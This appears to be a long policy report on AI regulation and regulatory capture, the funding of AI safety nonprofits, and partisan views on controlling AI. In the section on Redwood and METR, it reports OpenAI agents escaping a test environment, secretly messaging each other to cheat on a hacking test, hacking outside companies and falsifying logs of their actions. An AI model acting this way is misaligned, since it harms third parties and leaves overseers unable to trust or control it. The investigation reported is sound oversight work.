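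A week earlier, OpenAI had revealed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked at least two outside companies. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that even Altman, who usually favours rapid progress, then said the industry might have to slow down. The prisoner's dilemma is that each company would slow down if the others did, but loses by doing so alone. That is an honest reason to want the government involved. But a law can also solve the same problem for a cartel, whose members all profit from restricting supply but can each gain by cheating.

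The letter itself would place almost no burden on AI companies. Taxpayers would probably pay for much of the research into ways to monitor or limit AI development. If governments later used those tools, frontier developers would be affected first, through slower research, and their customers would wait longer for better models. The companies already ahead might gain if the limits also stopped newcomers from catching up. Many of the employees who signed presumably own shares in their employers, so they could lose from a slowdown or profit from a protected market.

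Scott (2026), in *Big Tech’s Debate Over “Open” and “Safe” AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned*, criticises the letter from a left-wing perspective. He fears it could make a few companies "indispensable to defining the dangers and writing the rules". He compares it with a letter supporting open-weight models, which the chip designer Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and 22 other companies and organisations published four days earlier. Scott thinks both letters would leave large companies in charge. Some backers of the open-weights letter, such as Nvidia, also had an obvious interest in it.

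Anthropic did not sign the letter on open weights. Willison (2026) notes that the company denied ever advocating a ban on open-weight models but called for a crackdown on "industrial-scale distillation", in which a developer trains its own model on the answers of another company's model. Distillation may help foreign governments obtain dangerous capabilities, as Anthropic fears, but it also lets competitors copy expensive products cheaply. A crackdown would therefore benefit Anthropic far more directly than a rule about risk assessments would.

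### Early government access to models

In February 2025, Vice President JD Vance suggested that AI companies asking for regulation might be trying to crush future competitors, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. By June 2026, his administration was restricting those companies' newest models, which would be hard to explain if the largest developers had captured the American government.

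On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order that asks developers to give the government access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. The order expressly rules out mandatory licensing. According to Just Security, the president could not lawfully have required licences without authority from Congress.

On 12 June the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Brennan Center (2026) describes the measure as a ban on foreigners using Fable 5, but Anthropic responded by withdrawing both models until 1 July. Anthropic claimed that officials had helped test its model and had assured the company that it was safe. Cato Institute (2026) objects that the government relied on verbal evidence, with no report of an evaluation by experts.

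Under government pressure, OpenAI then limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved partners. It objected at the time that such a process should not become "the long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026). In August the administration reportedly finished the framework for early access but refused to publish it.

An October analysis in Lawfare, a site about law and national security, calls the result a "de facto" licensing system, one that exists in practice but not in law. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, reaches much the same conclusion, as does the libertarian Cato Institute. Developers are not formally required to get approval, but they now know that the government may force them to withdraw a model released without it.

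In June, the immediate harm was to Anthropic, OpenAI and customers who lost access. Small developers with weaker models were largely unaffected. GPT-5.6's approved partners benefited because they could use it before their competitors. Over time, unpublished rules may also favour large developers, which can afford staff in Washington to find out what officials want. Saif Khan, a former Biden adviser quoted by PYMNTS, called the system "opaque, almost vibes-based".

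The government has also gained influence over the industry, because a company that needs informal approval for its next model has a reason to avoid criticising the officials who grant it. Stigler described influence in the other direction, from industries to their regulators.

### Capture by weakening or blocking rules

Capture can also lead to weak rules or none, which may be more profitable for a large company than strict ones. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) draws on interviews with 17 AI policy experts. The experts worried mainly that industry influence would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that put too much weight on some goals. They mentioned agenda-setting (influence over which problems policymakers consider) in 15 of the interviews, direct advocacy in 13, and influence over academics in 10.

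The interviews show what informed people feared in 2024, before most of the current disputes, but not how often industry influence changed a law. Lobbying records are more objective. According to MIT Technology Review, OpenAI's federal lobbying spending rose from $260,000 in 2023 to $1.76 million in 2024, and Anthropic's rose from $280,000 to $720,000. Meta spent about $24 million in 2024 on all subjects. These totals show how hard the companies tried to influence Washington, but not whether they wanted stricter or looser rules.

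Large AI developers have sometimes opposed regulation. In 2023, while Altman was publicly calling for regulation, OpenAI lobbied to weaken parts of the European Union's AI Act, according to documents obtained by Time. In 2024, OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, a stricter forerunner of SB 53, and California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed it. Companies can oppose a bill because they honestly think it is bad, as some academics did with SB 1047. But these cases are hard to reconcile with the idea that large developers always want more regulation.

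The best recent example is a draft federal bill that Anthropic quietly gave to congressional offices and Politico published in October 2026. The draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that had escaped its developer's control.

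Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, sets out what safety advocates disliked:

- The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, which would give no special weight to the department's judgment or the evaluators'.
- The court would have to consider the harm that blocking the model might do to the developer, its users and the public, but the draft did not mention the harm of letting the model go ahead.
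- Outside evaluators could certify themselves, and the department could never set standards for them.
- The bill would override state laws on frontier AI, including SB 53.

Hashim considers the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in July, but praises its provisions on company security and on models that escape containment. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI who often criticises Anthropic, also found the draft stronger in some ways and weaker in others. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode said the draft made him "viscerally angry".

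Anthropic had an understandable reason to want the courts involved. The administration had declared it a supply-chain risk and forced it to withdraw two models. Court review would protect a company from political retaliation, but it would also make a dangerous model harder to stop. After the criticism, Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, said the company would revise the language on state laws. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his explanation that the draft put earlier proposals into legal form and left out some things Anthropic wanted.

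Sacks thought this draft covered too many companies, and safety advocates thought it restrained them too little. Both could be right, since a law can have a low threshold for coverage and weak requirements.

### Telling capture from honest agreement

A company may call for regulation because it wants to exclude competitors or because it sincerely fears AI, so its public support for a law is poor evidence of either motive. Its private requests to legislators are better evidence. If it campaigns for strict rules but asks for exemptions, overrides of state law or protection from lawsuits, regulatory capture becomes a more likely explanation. Anthropic's October draft is evidence of this kind, because its terms on state laws and on blocking models favoured the company.

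Amodei's November essay is evidence against regulatory capture. He wrote that federal law should be "a floor rather than a ceiling" and that states should be free to go further in most areas. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him adding that obeying AI regulations should not protect companies from liability. Both positions would cost Anthropic money. But the essay came six weeks after the leak, so the backlash may have influenced it, and an essay commits the company to less than a bill does.

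How a company responds to amendments can also show which of the two motives it has. A company that cares mainly about safety should still support a bill after legislators exempt small competitors or add a requirement that hurts the company more than its rivals, while one that wants protection from competition should lose interest. To test this fairly, researchers would need a record of what each company asked for as a bill changed, but most of those conversations are private.

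Once a law is in force, its effects matter more than anyone's motives. If SB 53 protects the largest developers, we should see fewer companies entering the market than before, and developers approaching $500 million in revenue selling themselves or giving up training frontier models. There are too few frontier developers to reliably compare companies just above the threshold with those just below it, as economists normally would. The cost of computing also keeps out most newcomers with or without the law.

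## Who funds AI safety work, and does the money shape its conclusions?

Many of the people who argue about AI regulation work for nonprofits that test models, train researchers or advise legislators. Few of these organisations sell much, so they rely mainly on grants. A handful of rich donors supply most of the money, and some of these donors have also invested in companies their grantees study.

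### Who gives how much

Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists 13 funders, including Manifund itself, a website where donors can back projects directly. The largest by far is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Most of its money comes from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Many of its early staff sympathised with effective altruism, a movement that seeks to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good.

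| Funder | Main source of money | AI safety grants, 2025 ($ million) | Expected in 2026 ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Moskovitz and Tuna, with other donors | 409 | 1,000 |
| OpenAI Foundation | Its stake in OpenAI | 0 | 250 |
| Longview Philanthropy | Wealthy donors it advises | 60 | 200 |
| Macroscopic | A Swiss nonprofit that also invests | 30 | 100 |
| Astralis Foundation | More than a dozen donors | Not listed | 100 |
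| Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) | Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, joined in 2026 by Moskovitz | 35 | 64 |
| Seven others | Various | 32 | 138 |
| **Total** | | **566** | **1,852** |

Coefficient's share of the listed money was therefore about 72% in 2025 and should be about 54% in 2026. Many of the figures are best guesses, and some money appears twice because funders give to each other. Astralis deployed more than $30 million in its first 18 months. If $30 million of that fell in 2025, Coefficient's share that year would drop to 69%.

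The shares are grouped by organisation rather than by donor. Berger (2026) reports in *2025 Letter from the CEO* that Coefficient directed over $1 billion to all causes in 2025, more than $200 million of it from people other than Moskovitz and Tuna. Moskovitz is also funding $29 million of the $63 million that the SFF recommended in its main round for 2026.

Older sources give Coefficient a smaller share. *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, a critical essay, puts it at 30% to 40% of AI safety funding since 2017. One reason is that Coefficient used to give much less. By its own count, which differs slightly from Manifund's, it committed $168 million to technical safety, security and training in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. The essay also claims to cover money from any source, whereas Manifund's table leaves out what AI companies spend on their own safety teams and most of what governments spend.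 If companies and governments had spent another $600 million in 2025 (an invented figure), Coefficient's 72% would have become 35%:

409 ÷ (566 + 600) = 0.35

The essay isn't reliable enough for a precise figure, because it describes the same $336 million first as Coefficient's spending on AI safety and later as its spending on all causes. The higher share is more relevant to nonprofits seeking grants, since they can't apply for money from a company's internal budget.

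AI companies give less cash to outside safety researchers than large philanthropists do. Their joint AI Safety Fund began in 2023 with more than $10 million and now seems to be winding down. The companies also provide computing power. In October 2026, Nvidia promised British safety and security researchers computing power that it valued at $250 million over five years.

### Can Coefficient spend $1 billion on AI safety in 2026?

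Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects it to give away $2 billion in 2026 (Smith, 2026, *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*). About half is going to global health charities recommended by the charity evaluator GiveWell, according to TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*. This leaves about $1 billion for everything else, including AI, biosecurity and farm animal welfare.

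But Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) forecasts more than $1 billion for AI safety and had counted over $150 million for biosecurity by September. With the global health money, the total is at least $2.15 billion before any spending on animals.

The most likely explanation is that some of these figures are commitments and others are payments. Coefficient has recommended $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, for example, and most of that would reach Epoch after 2026. The global health money may also take longer than a year to spend. In *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026), GiveWell expects its grants from all donors to approach or exceed $1 billion this year. So $1 billion is a believable forecast of what Coefficient will commit to AI safety in 2026, but it is probably more than its grantees will receive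 that year.

### Funded advisers in Washington

In October 2023 the Politico reporter Brendan Bordelon published *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. He found that Open Philanthropy was funding technology fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks through a nonprofit, the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Critics told him the network steered officials toward speculative catastrophes and away from harms AI was already causing. They also suspected that its preferred policies, such as licences for powerful models, would help OpenAI and Anthropic, with which Open Philanthropy's leaders had close ties.

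Horizon describes itself as nonpartisan, and the offices that host its fellows choose whom to take. Congress also has few technical experts, so an office that refuses outside help may have to rely on lobbyists. Bordelon's evidence was stronger on who paid the fellows than on what they changed. Showing influence on policy would require finding a bill or briefing that would have been different without the fellows.

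Technology companies, like effective altruists, funded congressional advisers. That December, Bordelon reported that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia were helping to pay for AI fellows in the Senate through a long-established scientific association. Those companies had a more direct financial interest in the laws than Open Philanthropy did.

### Gebru and Torres on the ideas behind AGI

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's ethical AI team until 2020, and the philosopher Émile Torres made a broader criticism in *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024). The acronym stands for seven overlapping movements, including transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism, the view that improving the distant future is a moral priority. Gebru and Torres trace these movements to 20th-century eugenics. They argue that the same ideas inspire both the companies racing to build AGI and many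 of the people who warn about it, so a debate between the two leaves out anyone who doubts that AGI is worth building.

In *Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL* (2023), James Hughes and Eli Sennesh had already objected that an earlier version of this argument treats people with conflicting politics as one conspiracy. Tallinn is a good test of both views because he led Anthropic's first large funding round, but his priorities as a donor include speed limits and off-switches for AI, which would restrain Anthropic.

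The history of an idea also can't show whether it is true. Gebru and Torres make a separate engineering argument that nobody can properly test a system meant to do everything, and that developers should instead build tools with a defined purpose. A safety researcher could accept this argument without accepting their claims about eugenics.

In *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence*, Torres (2026) still makes the democratic argument, accusing AI companies of deploying extremely dangerous technologies without the public's consent. Many recipients of Coefficient's funding would agree. Gebru's research institute started with money from the Ford and MacArthur foundations, among others, so some critics of philanthropic influence also depend on philanthropists.

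### One big funder

Some of the sharpest complaints come from people who share the funders' aims. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* quotes the founder of a small safety organisation who described the field as "effectively one big funder, and your job is to convince them." Coefficient had turned down his request for $1 million, so he has reason to be bitter, but he also has first-hand knowledge. According to the essay, only a few dozen people worldwide make grants for AI safety, and many of them are junior. If they all overlook the same good project, it may have no other source of funding.

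Coefficient Giving accepts much of this. In *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), it acknowledged having "a concentrated share" of the funding and said that other donors could correct its blind spots. It also admitted it had been slow to see how useful technical safety research had become. Many of its main grantees want less than half of their money to come from any single source, and Coefficient sometimes offers to match what other donors give.

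Its later changes have sped up decisions but have not brought in more outsiders. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides its main investigator. Newer funds do add decision-makers. Lightcone Commons, which started in 2026, has 15 part-time evaluators, though several are well-known writers from the same circles. Its first donors include Moskovitz and Tallinn.

### Money from AI companies' shares

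The funders are already not fully independent of AI companies. When Anthropic announced its first large funding round in May 2021, it named Tallinn, Moskovitz, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the organisation now called Macroscopic as investors. These four may since have sold or given away their shares. Funders connected with them gave about $484 million of the $566 million in Manifund's table for 2025, or 85%. Moskovitz's Facebook fortune also ties him to Meta, Facebook's parent company, which is a frontier developer.

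Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and joined the company's technical staff in January 2025. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* found no evidence that these ties had influenced Coefficient's grants.

In October 2026 Coefficient announced that when it and Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation invest in AI companies, they will by default donate the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation. This removes a financial reason to favour those companies. The policy covers investments made as part of their philanthropy, but not necessarily everything their donors own.

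Much more of this money may be coming. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, and many employees plan to donate as well. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, said in June that it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for "AI resilience", which includes model safety and defences against biological and cyber threats. An OpenAI co-founder runs that programme. The foundation had not published a list of those grants by 1 November, so outsiders can't tell whether any support OpenAI's critics.

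Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated that this wealth could create about $370 billion in philanthropic assets. If the donors gave away 10% a year, that would be $37 billion, which Berger rounded to about $40 billion:

$370 billion × 10% = $37 billion a year

The calculation depends heavily on the assumed rate of giving and the price of AI shares. At a giving rate of 5% a year, the total would be $18.5 billion. Ransohoff's range extends to $100 billion with higher valuations and faster giving, according to CGD's *Putting the AI Windfall to Work* (2026). The projection also assumed that Anthropic and OpenAI would both go public, which Anthropic did in November 2026.

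Most of the money would probably go to other causes, such as global health. But 5% of $37 billion would equal the total Manifund expects its listed funders to give to AI safety in 2026, so even a small share could make AI company wealth the field's main source of funding. A few advisers may direct much of this money. Pirate Wires' *Meet Effective Altruism's New Kingmakers* predicts that the new donors will rely on Coefficient, Longview and similar groups. Asked whether Coefficient was becoming the "Anthropic Foundation", Berger told Smith that it definitely was not.

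TNW points out that a sharp fall in AI shares would also shrink the budget for scrutinising AI companies. Donors could reduce this risk by selling shares early or giving nonprofits several years' money at once. The field has already had one funding shock, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in 2022 and its charitable fund's grantees faced demands to return money. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* reports that the collapse still worries likely recipients, although it also quotes the view that nobody could reclaim donations from legitimately earned Anthropic shares.

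### Redwood, METR and the OpenAI investigation

Redwood Research is an example of a group that depends on one funder. The nonprofit laboratory studies how people could use AI models safely even if the models were trying to evade their control. Open Philanthropy recommended $9.42 million in grants when Redwood was new, then $10.7 million over 18 months from August 2022, and later another $5.3 million. According to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, Redwood's annual revenue fell from $10 million in 2023 to $22,060 in 2024, when it spent $2.9 million. Charities often record a grant as revenue when the donor promises it, so the fall may look worse than it was. In November 2025 Coefficient awarded Redwood $36,566,000, and by September 2026 its staff had recommended more than $70 million over the next two years.

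In July 2026, OpenAI's escaped agents hacked companies including Hugging Face, and OpenAI invited outsiders to study the attack. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers could lose control of AI agents, spent six days at OpenAI in July and August with Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist.

On 26 August, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents had discovered a way to talk to one another although they were supposed to be isolated. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, mostly about how to cheat on a hacking test, and about 700 of them joined the attack. The attack seemed to be aimed more at learning how the test was scored than at stealing its answers. Some agents also learned to falsify the records of their own actions.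 About 7% of the transcripts the team checked contained successful falsifications, all small.

OpenAI paid nothing for this work, though the team used roughly $400,000 in free credits to run OpenAI's models. METR takes no money from AI companies and now refuses donations from frontier companies' employees. *ElizabethBarnes’s quick takes* describes an earlier rule that allowed such donations if they came from people outside senior decision-making and made up less than half of METR's funding.

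OpenAI had more influence through access than through money. It set the scope, which excluded earlier incidents during training, the quality of OpenAI's own investigation, and its plans to prevent a repeat. It could remove any non-public information, and it limited the agents' raw reasoning to 30 published excerpts. Wijk and colleagues state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note it. They also received more data after complaining that the first sets were incomplete.

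Wijk and colleagues also worried that if they treated OpenAI harshly, other companies might not invite outsiders in after the next accident. They write with unusual frankness that this concern affected judgment calls about drafting, editing and redaction, but that they stand by their substantive claims.

Coefficient's money would, if anything, push Redwood in the opposite direction, because Coefficient thinks advanced AI could be catastrophic and an alarming finding supports that view. Berger and his colleagues have since cited the investigation as a sign that their early grants were wise. Cotra also worked at Open Philanthropy before she joined METR. The published findings include both alarming and reassuring details, but that doesn't show whether either pressure had an effect. OpenAI could test this by giving the same transcripts to a second team with different funders.

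### Choosing topics and people

A funder can influence a field by deciding which questions researchers study, which researchers get to study them, or what they report once they have their data. Only the last distorts a study, but all three affect what the public hears.

There is good evidence that money is linked to the choice of research topics. *A Narrowing of AI Research?* (Joel Klinger, Juan Mateos-Garcia and Konstantinos Stathoulopoulos, 2020) found that AI research involving companies covered a smaller range of topics than academic research. Company researchers concentrated on methods that need a lot of data and computing power, and wrote less about AI's social and ethical effects. In AI safety, funders select topics openly by publishing lists of what they want to support.

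Funders also choose whom to support, sometimes on political grounds. Coefficient says that some conservative groups might do useful work on AI policy but "may not be a good fit" for Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation. In October 2026 the SFF withdrew a grant recommended for the researcher John Wentworth because of public statements it found objectionable. Private donors are entitled to make such choices, and Coefficient looks for other donors who might support the groups it passes over. But the choices affect which political views have paid staff supporting them.

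Suppose 50 researchers think AI is very dangerous and 50 think it isn't. A funder who takes the danger seriously finds 20 people in the first group and 5 in the second convincing, and funds them. If each writes one honest paper reflecting their views, 80% of the papers will support the view that AI is very dangerous, although the 100 researchers are evenly divided. To detect this, a reader would have to know who applied for money and who was turned down, because checking the papers for errors would not reveal it.

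### Distorted results

The best evidence on whether funding distorts research comes from medicine. The Cochrane review *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh et al., 2017) combined 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Sponsored studies were 27% more likely to report results in favour of the sponsor's product and 34% more likely to draw favourable conclusions. If half of the other studies reported favourable results, about 64% of the sponsored ones would. Standard measures of study quality did not explain the gap. A company can run a careful trial and still favour its drug by comparing it with a weak alternative.

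A funder can also decline to publish. Erick Turner and colleagues (2008) compared published antidepressant trials with the US drug regulator's records of the 74 studies it had received.

| Regulator's judgment | Studies | Published as positive | Published as not positive | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 11 | 3 | 22 |

Turner and colleagues found that 48 of 51 published studies of antidepressants, or 94%, appeared positive, compared with 51% of all registered studies. They could calculate both figures because companies had to register their trials with the regulator. AI companies and safety nonprofits keep no comparable public record of the experiments they start.

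The comparison with medicine fits AI companies better than it fits Coefficient. A developer that funds or conducts research on its own model has a product to sell, like a drug company. Coefficient does not sell AI, but its grantees may get larger budgets if the dangers look greater. Donors who hold AI shares also have a financial interest, but it could favor either conclusion, because a finding that powerful models need expensive safeguards might hurt a company or help it by hurting its smaller rivals.

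Some university researchers have these ties too. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2021) examined the funding of AI professors at four leading North American universities. More than half of those whose funding could be traced had received money from large technology companies. The study shows how common such funding is, but not whether it changed the professors' conclusions.

Nobody seems to have measured whether AI safety researchers with different funders reach different conclusions about the same question, and individual cases prove little. For example, SaferAI, which rates companies' safety practices, gets most of its money from Tallinn, an early Anthropic investor, and ranks Anthropic first. But according to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, it has also lowered Anthropic's score three times. Anthropic's practices may be the best of a poor set, or its rating may be slightly too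 high.

A fair test would give the same model to several teams with different funders, including company researchers, and require each team to register its methods in advance and publish every result. Anyone could run this test on an open-weight model, but testing a closed model would require its developer to grant access, either voluntarily or because a law required it.

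## How do left and right divide over control of AI?

Some people whose AI fortunes may soon fund safety research already fund election campaigns. They disagree about regulation, but donors on each side give to both Democrats and Republicans because the dispute over who should control AI splits each party.

### On the left

For many on the left, the main problem is corporate power. *Artificial Power* (2025), from the AI Now Institute, a research group in New York, argues that debating whether chatbots are useful distracts from whether a few companies should have so much power over work and public services. Safety rules alone don't reassure people who think this way, since a company could pass every test and still dominate the economy. Scott's complaint about the "Pacing the Frontier" letter belongs to this tradition.

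The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna doubt that AI is as capable as its makers claim. In *The AI Con* (2025), they describe chatbots as machines that produce plausible text without understanding it. They fear most that employers and governments will believe the makers' claims and dismiss people who do a job well, leaving the public with a poor substitute. They regard warnings about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, as advertising. Models have improved greatly since the book came out, which weakens its claims about capability. Its warning about bad substitutes holds up better, because an employer can replace people with a model that does only part of their job.

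Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont also worries about workers, but he takes the companies' forecasts seriously and wants to stop them from coming true. In October 2025 his Senate staff used ChatGPT to help estimate that AI and automation could replace almost 100 million American jobs in ten years. In September 2026 he and Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would also pause the development of advanced AI. In Bender and Hanna's view, the superintelligence that the bill would ban is imaginary.

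### On the right

Technology investors such as Marc Andreessen and David Sacks mostly want the government not to interfere. In *Why AI Will Save the World*, Andreessen says the greatest risk is that China wins global dominance in AI. He also fears a protected cartel of approved companies, and Sacks accuses Anthropic of this kind of regulatory capture.

Populists and religious conservatives distrust these investors. Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri told the National Conservatism Conference in September 2025 that AI's builders were pursuing a transhumanist project, an attempt to outgrow human limits, at working people's expense. A few months earlier, the evangelical pastors Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez had written an open letter to President Trump. They welcomed AI that cures diseases but opposed smarter-than-human machines that nobody knows how to control. This group most fears that people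 will lose their dignity if machines take their jobs or their place in creation.

National security advocates share Andreessen's fear of China but often want more government control. Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for tighter limits on AI chip exports in *Trump Can Keep America's AI Advantage* (2025). Sacks has defended selling some of those chips to China, arguing that Chinese developers will then depend on American technology.

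### Who works with whom in Congress

In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to drop a proposed multi-year ban on state AI regulation. Technology investors had supported the ban, while Democrats and the populist right had campaigned against it. That October Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser, both signed a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and the public wants it.

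The proposals in the 2025–26 Congress produced similar pairings. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes the three newest in the table: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act.

| Proposal | Known backers | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Sanders (independent), Casar (Democrat) | Bans superintelligence and pauses advanced development |
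| FRONTIER Act | Lori Trahan (Democrat) | Creates a regulator that can block dangerous models |
| MONITOR Act | Adam Schiff (Democrat) | Requires approval before an advanced model's release |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Includes one Republican | Puts government evaluators inside AI companies |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Hawley (Republican), Richard Blumenthal (Democrat) | Requires federal testing of advanced models |
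| GAIN AI Act | Jim Banks (Republican), Elizabeth Warren (Democrat) | Gives American buyers priority over Chinese ones for AI chips |

A Republican worried about China and a Democrat worried about corporate power jointly backed the GAIN AI Act, which Nvidia opposed. Hawley and Blumenthal likewise supported the same testing rule for different reasons. But such partnerships are easier to find in 2025 than in late 2026, when Democrats led most new proposals to regulate frontier developers.

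One likely reason is that Trump presents fast construction of AI and data centres as the key to American competitiveness, so a Republican who proposes strict limits has to oppose him. Trump has preferred voluntary promises from developers. In early October he announced that several leading developers had agreed to safety principles that included independent audits, according to a Taiwanese news report, 商傳媒's *美國選民憂 AI 威脅，近六成批川普與國會未嚴肅看待* (2026). The agreements set no penalty for breaking them.

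### What voters want

Republican voters favour AI regulation more than their party's record in Congress suggests. The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked Americans whether the government had done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Agsten and Bruine de Bruin report a similar question from a University of Southern California survey in *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI* (2026). Navigator Research, a progressive polling group, published *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and the Taiwanese report includes the results of a Reuters/Ipsos poll.

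| Poll in 2026 | Sample | View | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annenberg, June–July | 1,320 adults | Government has done too little to regulate AI | 80% | 61% | 58% |
| Southern California, October | 2,980 adults | Government is doing too little to regulate AI | 86% | 72% | 68% |
| Navigator, October | Size not in its summary | Want more regulation of AI | 74% | 56% | 61% |
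| Reuters/Ipsos, October | Registered voters | Support stricter government regulation | 80% | Not reported | 61% |

Annenberg interviewed only 157 independents, so its figure for them could be wrong by about ten points. It interviewed 515 Republicans, and their figure would probably stay above half even allowing for sampling error. Four pollsters who worded the question differently all found that most Republicans favor more regulation, which is stronger evidence than any single percentage.

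The questions are vague, however. Someone who says there is "too little" regulation could want labels on AI-generated pictures, tests for frontier models or a complete ban. Other polls narrow the range a little. In September, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found 86% support for independent safety standards. AP's *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) found that 64% held that view. The typical American therefore seems closer to Amodei's slower pace than to Sanders's ban or Andreessen's acceleration, though none of these pollsters asked people to choose among the three.

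Party matters more when people are asked how serious AI's dangers are. In *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI*, YouGov reported in September that 53% of Democrats called AI's risks very serious, compared with 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans. The parties also split over international cooperation in a May Fox News poll, in which six in ten Democrats wanted the United States to coordinate AI regulation with other countries and six in ten Republicans wanted it to act independently.

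Fear of China does not seem to stop voters from wanting AI regulated. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports that in April most voters preferred stricter regulation, even if America lost its lead in AI as a result. Republicans were less supportive of regulation than Democrats, but more of them supported it than opposed it.

Republican opinion has moved fastest on data centres. Annenberg found that the share of Republicans opposed to new ones in their area rose from 39% in February and March to 54% in June and July, while the share of Democrats rose from 57% to 69%. Over the same months, the share of all adults who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI rose only from 65% to 68%. People can object to a data centre near them without having an opinion about superintelligence.

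Neither party has a clear advantage with voters on AI. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) describes a September poll by The New York Times and Siena in which slightly more voters trusted Republicans to handle AI. A week later, Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* reported a significant advantage for Democrats, even though Rasmussen's polls often favour Republicans.

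### Whom they trust

People's trust in the government to regulate AI depends partly on who runs it. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) surveyed 5,119 adults in February and compared their answers with answers from 2024, when Joe Biden was president. The table gives the percentage with little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI, counting people who lean toward a party as members of it.

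| Little or no confidence in | Republicans, 2024 | Republicans, 2026 | Democrats, 2024 | Democrats, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The US government to regulate AI effectively | 70% | 61% | 54% | 74% |
| US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 60% | 53% | 59% | 65% |

Democrats had trusted government more than Republicans did, but this reversed after the presidency changed parties. Democrats also became less confident in companies, while Republicans became more confident in them, perhaps because AI executives had drawn close to Trump. Most Republicans still distrusted both government and companies.

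A Democrat can want more regulation and still doubt that the Trump administration would do it well. This helps to explain why voters prefer regulators outside politics. When Navigator asked people to pick the three bodies they would most trust to regulate AI, 48% chose independent experts from outside government and industry. A new federal agency was chosen by 33%, and AI companies and an international organisation by 21% each.

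Agsten and Bruine de Bruin found deeper distrust when they asked about data centres. Some 71% of Americans did not trust big technology companies at all to act in society's interest, and 59% said the same of the national government. Majorities of Republicans and of daily AI users also distrusted the companies.

Annenberg separately asked whether Washington or the states should lead on regulating AI. In February and March, 52% chose the federal government, 15% chose the states and 33% were unsure, with only modest differences between the parties. The industry could cite this in favour of one national law, but people who want Washington to lead may not want it to cancel existing state laws, especially before it has passed a replacement.

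### Two networks of super PACs

A super PAC may raise and spend unlimited sums on US elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. Two networks of super PACs have opposed each other on AI.

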